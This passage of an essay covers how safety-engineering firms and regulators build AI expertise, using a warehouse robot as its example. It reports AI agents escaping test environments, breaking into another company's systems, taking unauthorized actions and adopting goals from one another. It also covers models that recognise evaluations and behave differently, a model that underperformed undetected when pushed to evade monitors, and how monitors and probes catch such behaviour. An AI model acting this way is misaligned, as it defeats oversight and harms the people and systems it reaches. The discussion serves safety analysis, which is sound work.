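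The test had another weakness. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had answered correctly before the incident. The agents rarely gave up on a task, even when it seemed impossible, and some turned to increasingly risky strategies. A safety engineer would routinely ask what a machine does when it can't finish its job. The warehouse robot stops, but these agents had no comparable fallback. Explaining why they were so persistent took specialist knowledge, because OpenAI had to examine what its training had rewarded.

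Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces three of its incidents to a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment, which is a matter for ordinary security engineering. A letter to Anthropic from the office of US Rep. Casar says the earliest went undetected for about three months. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. But AI specialists' work fell short too. Anthropic admits in a separate review that its auditing before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

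The companies were reviewing themselves, and they mostly describe controls that failed, so judging which expertise was missing involves some interpretation. Still, a safety or security engineer would recognise a good deal of the list.

OpenAI's later response also includes a very simple safeguard. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the responsible approach is for OpenAI to train its most advanced models with no live internet access. Like the laser scanner, this works whatever the reason for the misbehaviour, provided the barrier holds. It is of limited use to the warehouse, because an agent that orders parts has to reach the suppliers.

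### Tests that may not predict use

Anthropic's failed audit supports the argument that engineers need specialist knowledge because an agent may behave differently when its surroundings look like a test. This argument doesn't apply to the people detector, which gives the same answer to the same image whether the image comes from a test set or the warehouse.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that models sometimes recognise when they are being evaluated and behave differently as a result. A model can also mistake a real environment for a test. The letter from Rep. Casar's office quotes Anthropic's account of a model that correctly reasoned that an action would be a real attack if its environment were real, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation.

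Recognition can badly distort a failure rate. Let r be the share of test tasks that the model recognises as tests, e_t its failure rate on those, and e_u its failure rate when it doesn't suspect a test. Then

measured failure rate = r × e_t + (1 − r) × e_u

Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent exceeds its permissions in one task in 1,000 when it doesn't detect that it is being tested, and in one in 100,000 when it does. If it detects 90% of the test tasks, the measured rate is about 1.1 in 10,000, roughly a ninth of the rate when it doesn't detect a test. Running more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this bias.

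An engineer with working AI knowledge can ask the developer for r and use it to correct the figure. Estimating r takes a specialist, who has to search the model's reasoning or internal activity for signs of recognition, which some models may not show.

The claim that a model can't do a particular dangerous thing also depends on how the model behaves under test. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, include such claims among the types that appear in AI safety cases, and note that developers discover a model's capabilities after training instead of designing them in. A test can show that a model lacks a capability only if the model performs as well as it can.

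One reason for doubt is that OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor than its predecessor through its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), according to the model's *Safety overview* (2026). In tests where OpenAI pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected.

OpenAI also calls Astra better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. This is an improvement only if the monitors still catch what they used to. OpenAI's doubts about that rest largely on tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors, so Astra may well be the safer model. But an engineer who compared only the number of flags would not see that the monitors may be catching less.

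Some failures escape tests because nobody thought to test for them. When OpenAI staff began using a model trained for long tasks, they found new kinds of failure that the company's evaluations had not covered. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the company suspended access and turned those failures into new tests. Safety engineers have long responded to accidents in much the same way.

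### How much the specialists understand

Even the specialists who trained the models failed to predict these problems. They cannot determine how an agent will fail from its parameters, just as they cannot for a people detector. Anthropic calls its own efforts to find and prevent such behaviour "unsettled science". A safety engineer who spent five years becoming a machine learning specialist would have the same gaps in knowledge, and the company might have done better to spend the money on restricting what its agents can access.

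Interpretability research, the study of how a model's internal activity explains its behaviour, could in principle close those gaps, and some of its methods were in everyday use by 2026. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a monitoring system whose first layer uses probes to detect patterns in a model's internal activity. Other models then examine the monitored model's reasoning and tool use, and the system alerts a person if someone may need to intervene.

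OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through this system. It raised an alert roughly 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment, more than 30 hours before they broke into the other company's systems. This was a relatively easy test because OpenAI had already studied the incident in detail. A new incident in September was a fairer test, and the system flagged it within 15 minutes. However, one case is limited evidence, and because the system has several layers, its success doesn't show how much the probes contributed.

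Detecting misbehaviour quickly is also different from understanding the model well enough to predict what it will do. A specialist can use a probe to detect a familiar pattern, but not to predict the model's behaviour in a situation nobody has examined. Even so, 30 hours is long enough to shut down a computer cluster, so the specialist knowledge was valuable. Because that knowledge improved an outside check, it is hard to treat outside checks as a substitute for specialists.

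The written reasoning that these monitors examine may not stay readable. Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that runs the same layers of a network repeatedly. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies following its example and taking the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. If they are right, specialists could understand future models less well than today's, and limits on access would matter more.

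### Byrnes on high-reliability engineering

Steven Byrnes gives specialists' understanding even more weight in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that could do what the most capable people do, such as founding and running a company. Byrnes worked as a physicist at an engineering firm from 2015 to 2021, where colleagues built parts for missiles and spacecraft, and he has researched AI safety since. He doesn't claim to be an expert in high-reliability engineering.

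His colleagues first established exactly what a device had to do and in what conditions. They then modeled its performance from the properties of its parts and compared the predictions with measurements from tests. A device could pass a test and still show that its designers had misunderstood it. One of their components worked the first time in the sun's outer atmosphere, where nobody could have tried it beforehand.

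Byrnes thinks the first step, writing a specification, is impossible for AGI. Nobody could have given Jeff Bezos a specification for a modern cloud computing business when he founded Amazon in 1994, because no such business existed. An AI that creates that kind of value will also do things that nobody has described. One reader replied that AI companies already write long specifications of how their chatbots should behave, and keep extending them. That reader agreed with Byrnes about AGI, but thought the success of current practice made his argument less intuitive.

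Byrnes argues against relying on a list of things the AI must never do. In this view, a capable AI held to the letter of the list will find loopholes, while one that reliably obeys the spirit of the rules doesn't need a long list. Nobody knows how to build the second kind. Another reader suggested using Leveson's methods to specify the unwanted outcomes and the system states that make them possible. This approach is more reliable, at least for today's agents, because it doesn't depend on the agent's obedience. For example, engineers can rule out the state "the agent can change the robot's safety controller" by giving the agent no connection to that controller.

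Other readers hoped to get reliability from smaller pieces, and one proposed making a model 99.99% reliable at narrow tasks. Byrnes compared this to a car that works perfectly on a warm, dry indoor track and then has to drive fast in cold rain. Engineers can rely on the track results only if they understand the car well enough to predict how it will perform in the rain.

Copies of one model are likely to fail together, as two similar people detectors would. This would limit the redundancy that another reader saw in a data centre full of AIs. OpenAI also found that agents in its incident adopted goals from one another.

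Byrnes nevertheless considers the engineers' practices the bare minimum, because the first AGIs with real power will have to behave well without a trial run. He says he doesn't know how to apply the practices to them. Bloomfield and Rushby would object to the premise, since they consider AGI remote and attention to it a distraction. But the point about the car in the rain applies to any agent, AGI or not, that works in conditions its developers couldn't test. Addressing it requires an understanding that no machine learning course can yet teach.

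### Safety cases at AI developers

AI developers have started to borrow from safety engineering. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Ideally, these documents would amount to safety cases. OpenAI calls this ideal an "aspirational north star" and admits that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability adds complexity.

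The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines in more detail. Some would be familiar to any safety engineer, such as records of the agents' activity that nobody can alter, and a monitor that calls an on-duty person and automatically pauses a run. Others need a machine learning specialist. For example, developers should track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set a rate at which work must stop. The software that scores a model's answers shouldn't have access to the model's reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide things in it.

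People from both fields are pushing in this direction. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he left, wants AI companies to have the layers of redundancy found in nuclear power plants, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), written at the University of York, where AMLAS was developed, re-examines the foundations of safety cases for the most advanced AI. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's plan would be "miles ahead" of current practice if carried out in full, but wasn't sure it would be enough.

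By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to public release. During training, it relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it can't yet fully rely on alignment. It gives alignment more weight as models gain access to the outside world. Bloomfield and Rushby would probably approve of the layered safeguards but not of the growing reliance on alignment.

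The September guidelines cover training but not deployment, and no developer can review every setting where its agent might be used. A company that buys an agent therefore has to make the safety case for its own use. Its engineers can decide which accounts the agent gets, what it may do without approval and how to cut it off. But they can't determine on their own how the model behaves when it isn't treating the situation as a possible test, so they need evidence from the developer's specialists, and preferably from independent specialists too.

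## How engineering organisations can build the knowledge

A company that asks a developer for evidence needs someone who can judge it. To build that knowledge, it makes more sense to start by identifying the decisions that depend on AI than by booking a course, because a technician who wires up a laser scanner and an engineer who accepts a new version of the people detector need to know very different things.

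Suppose the warehouse robot's manufacturer has a 40-person safety department responsible for the robots at every customer's site. The department could search last year's records for decisions that might have gone wrong because somebody misunderstood the AI. These might include accepting a detector update, raising the speed limit near some shelves, letting the robots into a building with skylights, and closing a near-miss report as "operator error". The department should record who actually made each decision, because it may not be the person named in the procedure. For example, a technician may have closed the near-miss report without an engineer seeing it, even if the procedure required an engineer to review it.

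The department can then give each role a level of knowledge, using the earlier list of tasks. This allocation is illustrative:

| Role | People | Level | A decision that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site technicians and inspectors | 18 | General | Whether a robot's odd behaviour is worth reporting |
| Engineers for brakes, batteries, wiring and scanners | 10 | General | Whether to consult a colleague before moving a camera |
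| Engineers who write hazard analyses and safety requirements | 6 | Working | How fast the robot may go where only the detector protects people |
| Engineers who review suppliers' evidence | 3 | Working | Whether to accept a new version of the detector |
| Release manager | 1 | Working | Whether to stop a release |
| Machine learning specialists | 2 | Specialist | Whether a spurious cue explains a run of misses |

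That makes 28 people with general knowledge, ten with working knowledge and two specialists. A company that trained its own detector would need more specialists, and one that bought a single, rarely changing model might need none on its staff. The table also shows that the department has only one release manager, which is a weakness unrelated to AI. One of the three reviewers should be able to stand in.

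### Finding the gaps

The department could test how well the ten people in the middle group understand AI by giving them an old test report for the detector with ten flaws planted in it. It would learn more this way than by asking them, because people's ratings of their own competence are a poor guide. One flaw might be an average that hides the results for kneeling workers, and another might be figures measured before the supplier compressed the model. They should also review a sound report, so that somebody who objects to everything doesn't score well.

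If four of the ten find most of the flaws, the department has six people to train. The other 28 need perhaps half a day on the detector's errors and what to report, preferably with recordings from their own sites.

### What the courses offer

SAE International's *Machine Learning for Safety Experts* is a 13-hour course for safety engineers in the car industry. Participants must already know safety engineering, have applied the industry's safety standards and have a basic understanding of machine learning. They learn to derive safety requirements for a learned component, analyse its weaknesses, choose countermeasures and plan the safety work around it. Two researchers from Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, teach the course. SAE International gives credit only to participants who attend all of it and pass an assessment.

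The thirteen hours of teaching cover seven learning objectives, which leaves less than two hours for each on average. One objective is to evaluate how effective new machine learning techniques are at making a function safe, which specialists find hard. Thirteen hours is enough to teach an experienced safety engineer which questions to ask a supplier, but probably not how to recognise an evasive answer.

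Fraunhofer IKS's calendar lists a two-day session of its course *Machine Learning for Safety Experts* in October 2024. In September 2026, the institute's announced events included no new session, but it offers companies in-house training on the same subject.

A longer option is the four-day *Seminar* from Fraunhofer IESE, a sister institute. Its list price is €4,350 per person, including an exam. The first day covers the basics of safety engineering and AI. The next two cover protective measures, from specification and design to testing, analysis and data handling, and the last covers safety cases. The institute now runs the course only for individual companies, on dates agreed with each one.

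Other courses are shorter or cheaper. exida's *ML 301* took four online half-days in February 2026. SGS's *Safety for Artificial Intelligence AI2* takes three days and ends with a one-hour online exam and a personal certificate. carhs' *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for ADAS and ADS* is a two-day introduction for engineers who work on driver assistance and automated driving. In October 2025 it cost between €1,450 and €1,750, depending on the booking date.

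At Fraunhofer IESE's list price, training the six engineers would cost €26,100 and take 24 working days. Sending all 40 people would cost €174,000 and take 160 days, and most of them would learn things they would never use. Even the larger sum is probably less than two specialists' salaries for a year, so the price of courses isn't the main obstacle to building working knowledge.

The course organisers describe what they teach and how they examine it, but give no evidence that former participants find more hazards or judge suppliers' reports better. The outlines from SAE and the two Fraunhofer institutes don't mention language models, so the engineers responsible for the technicians' maintenance assistant would need to learn about invented answers and prompt injection elsewhere.

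Universities offer more depth. The University of York, which developed AMLAS, has long taught safety-critical systems to working engineers at master's level. A degree takes far more of an employee's time than a seminar, so it would suit one or two of the reviewers at most. The National Academies committee wants combined graduate courses. It says some on safe autonomy and trustworthy AI are emerging in the United States but a broader effort is needed, so a company can't count on hiring many of their graduates soon. The committee also suggests that practitioners mentor students and work with universities. The manufacturer could offer a student project on why its detector misses kneeling people, and might find a future employee that way.

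### Which way to teach

Courses require different backgrounds, even when the same organisation runs them. Fraunhofer IKS's *Machine Learning for safety-critical automotive functions* requires basic safety knowledge, and knowledge of machine learning is a bonus. Its *Bridge the gap* course, for industrial applications, requires a basic understanding of machine learning, and safety knowledge is the bonus. *Bridge the gap* is the closest of these courses to the warehouse robot, so a manager choosing by subject matter could easily send six safety engineers who may not have the required background.

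The manufacturer's department has good reason to teach AI to its safety engineers, because they make the decisions in the table. At the detector's supplier, developers choose the training images and set the confidence threshold long before any safety engineer sees the model. Teaching these developers safety engineering could prevent problems that the manufacturer would otherwise have to discover. Jonathan How, an MIT professor who served on the National Academies committee, likewise said that industry could further educate its existing engineers about safety regulations and how to build them into machine learning development (Frueh, 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*).

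Both kinds of teaching have limits. The AI practitioners Rismani and colleagues interviewed found it easier to name failures than to score them. A developer who has spent a morning on hazard analysis will know the vocabulary but not have the habit of imagining how things go wrong. A safety engineer has that habit, but after two days of teaching may still assume that a precise figure is reliable, as the students on the AI course did.

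Nobody seems to have run a trial comparing teaching AI to safety engineers with teaching safety to data scientists. If the supplier is willing, it may be most useful to teach both groups together, using the robot they are working on. Fraunhofer IESE designed its seminar for both groups. If they spent an afternoon drafting one page of the robot's safety case together, they would quickly learn whether they mean the same thing by "validated", which they would not learn in separate courses.

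### Hiring, lending and contracting

A short course won't produce the two specialists. AI developers, carmakers and banks also want to hire people who can train and inspect models, and a robot manufacturer probably can't match what the richest of them pay. But the manufacturer only needs someone who can retrain a detector, repair its calibration and alter images to find out what the detector relies on, and far more people can do that than can invent a new kind of network.

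The company may already employ an AI developer in a product team. Moving that developer into the safety department for a year lets the safety engineers ask questions in person, and the developer learns how they think. Fraunhofer IESE has staff who have worked in both safety engineering and data science. One researcher worked on uncertainty in the decisions of data-driven models as a student, joined the safety engineering department in 2021 to learn the basics, and moved to the data science department in 2023.

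However, a developer who helped build the people detector isn't independent enough to verify it, so the company would have to borrow somebody from another product or limit the original developer to explaining and advising.

Regulators often hire contractors for expertise they lack, as the UK's nuclear regulator did when it hired Adelard to write a study of AI safety. A contractor can start within weeks, but takes most of the knowledge away when the contract ends. The manufacturer can keep some of it by having one of its reviewers work alongside the contractor, then repeat the main test alone while the contractor is still available to answer questions.

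A department with only one specialist has none left if that person leaves. If each specialist has a 20% chance of leaving in any year (an invented figure), adding a second reduces the chance of losing them all that year from 20% to 4% (0.2 × 0.2), assuming they leave independently. The true chance is higher, as with two similar detectors, because their departures can be linked. A bad manager may drive both away, or the first to leave may recruit the second for a new employer.

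Specialists should write down how to run each test in enough detail for a reviewer with working knowledge to repeat it, and once a year a reviewer should do so without help. This won't replace a specialist's judgement when a result is strange, but it will keep the routine tests going if a specialist leaves and the company is looking for a successor. It also gives somebody else a chance to find the specialist's mistakes.

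### Checking what people can do

An exam at the end of a course can establish that someone remembers the material. To find out whether the course made any difference at work, the department can give the six engineers another report with new planted flaws and ask what share of the flaws they think they found. Suppose that the results, averaged over the group, look like this:

| | Flaws found | Flaws they believe they found |
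|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 30% | 50% |
| After the course | 50% | 90% |

These invented engineers are better at the task than they were, but they now overestimate themselves by 40 percentage points instead of 20, so they may be less likely to ask a specialist for a second opinion. A manager who looked only at exam results or only at confidence would miss the wider gap. Correcting it takes fairly little effort. The specialists can go through the missed flaws with each person, and the department can require a second reader for any report that a release depends on.

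People also improve because they have seen this kind of test before. The department can allow for that by sending three engineers on the course in spring and three in autumn, and testing all six in between. With groups of three, only a large difference in scores would be good evidence that the course works, but the department would notice if it had no effect.

Hazard analysis needs a similar check. Before consulting an AI, engineers can list the hazards of an older robot whose incidents the company knows well, and then compare their list with the incident records. They must not have worked on that robot, because otherwise the check would only measure their memory.

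### Keeping the knowledge current

Courses go out of date quickly. Fraunhofer IKS held the two-day course in October 2024, two months before ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, its specification on AI in road vehicles. The specification is now a main subject of Fraunhofer IKS's in-house automotive training, but anyone who took only the earlier course would have missed the document most relevant to their work. SGS covers ISO/PAS 8800 too, but its outline for a session in September 2026 still labelled TR 5469 as a document in preparation, more than two years after it was published. The outline may be the only part that was out of date, but it is worth asking a training company when it last revised its material.

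Knowledge of a particular model goes out of date even faster. The National Academies warn that small changes to the training data, the model's parameters, the system's configuration or its surroundings can have very large effects on behaviour. A yearly refresher could be out of date within a week if the supplier updates the detector. The department could instead hold a short session on what has changed after each new model version, new type of site or serious near miss. Reviewers who haven't judged a test report for a year could judge a practice report before a real one.

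Organisations also need to track who is trained and qualified. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects nuclear plants. Its Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Qualification Programs* found that many staff relied on personal reminders to complete mandatory refresher training. The audit also found that NRC offices kept qualification records in different ways, so the agency might not see where it lacked qualified people. A robot manufacturer could lose track too, but for 40 people a shared spreadsheet with a named owner would be enough.

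### What a company has to get from outside

Training can't tell the department what images the supplier used or which changes it plans to make. The department has to obtain that information, and it has most influence before the company signs the contract. It could ask for the following:

| What to ask for | What it helps the department decide | What to do if the supplier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Results for each kind of encounter, with the number of test images behind them | The robot's speed in each area | Set speeds as if the detector were not there |
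| Sources of the training data, and any existing network the supplier started from | Whether a second detector is likely to miss the same people | Claim no extra protection from the second detector |
| Notice of every change, with access to the old version for comparison | Which tests to repeat | Test every delivery as a new component |
| Failures and near misses at other customers' sites | Whether the hazard analysis has a gap | Rely on the company's own, slower experience |
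| A working copy for an independent tester | Whether the supplier's figures hold up | Test the detector on the robot, at low speed, away from people |

The last column matters because a small customer often won't get everything it asks for. The column also gives the supplier a commercial reason to cooperate, since a robot that has to move slowly past the shelves is harder to sell.

Even if it gets good answers, the department still has to run tests. The National Academies distinguish between evaluating a model and evaluating the whole system where it will be used. They say that methods for evaluating whole systems are much less developed, and that the research literature and standards contain little about evaluating systems already in operation. The contract should therefore reserve time for trials in the warehouse, which the supplier can't do on the manufacturer's behalf.

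An independent assessor can check both the supplier's evidence and the department's reading of it. The National Academies recommend that auditors periodically re-evaluate systems in service, as well as the monitoring built into them. They also want a publicly funded body to collect reports of crashes and near misses and publish safety analyses. Its experts would regularly change the test scenarios so that developers can't design a system just to pass them. A company can apply the same idea by letting its assessor choose the scenarios and keep them secret until the day of the test.

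The assessor needs to know AI, and a department with no specialist may struggle to tell whether a candidate does. A certificate from a three-day course is weak evidence. The planted-flaw report can be used to test candidates too, provided someone else prepared it. A candidate who finds eight of ten flaws and explains why each one matters is a better choice than one with more credentials.

None of this prevents an accident if the company releases the robot anyway. Knowledge has to reach a person who can stop the release, in this case the release manager. Four rules would make that authority real:

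- The release manager doesn't report to the person responsible for the delivery date.
- Missing evidence is a sufficient reason to stop, so the release manager doesn't have to prove that the robot is dangerous.
- Only one named executive can overrule the decision, and has to give the reasons in writing.
- The department counts how often the release manager stops a release and how often the executive overrules it.

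If the count stays at zero for several years while the detector changes every month, the department should find out whether the supplier is very good or the release manager has learned not to object. The second rule will cost money, because some releases will wait for evidence that then shows no problem. But without it, the burden of proof falls on the wrong person, as it did on the hospital physicist in the Therac-25 case.

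### How regulators build their own knowledge

Regulators face the same problem with less control, since they can't choose which AI a company brings to them. The NRC has been preparing since at least June 2021, when it held the first of its *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*. It was introductory, with half an hour each on the theory of machine learning and deep learning. By September 2025, the agency and two national laboratories were presenting a tabletop exercise in which they worked through the safety analysis of a machine learning system that monitors the condition of equipment. In March 2026, Richard Hawkins of York, AMLAS's lead author, gave a talk on assuring the safety of machine learning.

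The tabletop exercise is probably the most useful of these, because people had to apply what they knew to a specific case before a real application arrived. The robot manufacturer could do the same with a detector it is thinking of buying.

According to the NRC, a review of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides concluded in October 2024 that they were generally sufficient for AI, though some areas might need clarification. But a rule that requires adequate evidence only works if the reviewer can tell whether the evidence is adequate.

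In *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2025), the NRC Office of the Inspector General named AI among the agency's main challenges for the coming year. It wrote that the NRC must develop an AI-proficient workforce and be able to review plant operators' proposed uses of AI in good time. The report also describes a presidential order that requires the agency to reduce its staff, though some functions, such as licensing new reactors, may grow.

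"AI-proficient" can mean able to assess AI or able to use it, and the agency's plans have shifted from the first towards the second. An earlier NRC strategy, as Nuclear Engineering International describes it, had five goals, including readiness for regulatory decisions and a framework for reviewing applications of AI. *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, which Flanders issued as the NRC's chief AI officer in September 2025, sets three goals: to make staff more productive, to help them adopt AI tools, and to build the infrastructure and skills those tools need. None of the three is about judging AI in a nuclear plant. That work continues elsewhere in the agency, as the tabletop exercise shows, but learning to summarise documents with a language model doesn't teach an inspector to assess a model that monitors a cooling pump. A company that counts its staff's use of chatbots as AI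 training would be confusing the same two skills.

Audits of the NRC's general staffing suggest that progress will be slow. Auditors asked the agency to specify how managers should rank workforce gaps, and to count people who leave for reasons other than retirement. The agency began evaluating its planning process in October 2022, but Virkar (2026) reports in *Status of Recommendations* that both recommendations were still open in May 2026. Counting non-retirement departures matters especially for AI specialists, who are more likely to leave for a better offer than to retire.

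Cybersecurity is another digital speciality that the NRC had to add to its inspections, so its experience there suggests what problems it may face with AI. Brody's *NRC Inspector General Audits Agency’s Cybersecurity; Identifies Staffing Issues* reports that one audit found the agency had difficulty staffing its cybersecurity inspections. A later audit by the NRC Office of the Inspector General, *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s (NRC) Cybersecurity Inspection Program*, found that the agency had not clearly defined what inspectors must do to keep their training qualifications. These audits did not test NRC staff's knowledge of AI. They examined plans and records, so they can reveal weak management but not whether a particular reviewer would catch a bad safety case.

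The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation shares some of the work of building AI knowledge with regulators in other countries. In September 2024 it published a paper with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Canadian regulator on what to consider when developing AI for nuclear use. One of its staff also spoke at an NRC workshop in 2023. A small group of specialists can sensibly ask colleagues abroad for second opinions.

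The National Academies note that the US Federal Aviation Administration generally gets involved early in the development of an aircraft's safety systems, while NHTSA, the road-safety agency, more often comes in near the end. An aviation engineer can therefore ask for different training data while the developer is still collecting it. To use that opportunity, the agency needs people with working knowledge of AI at the start of a project, either on its own staff or at the outside research centres that regulators rely on.
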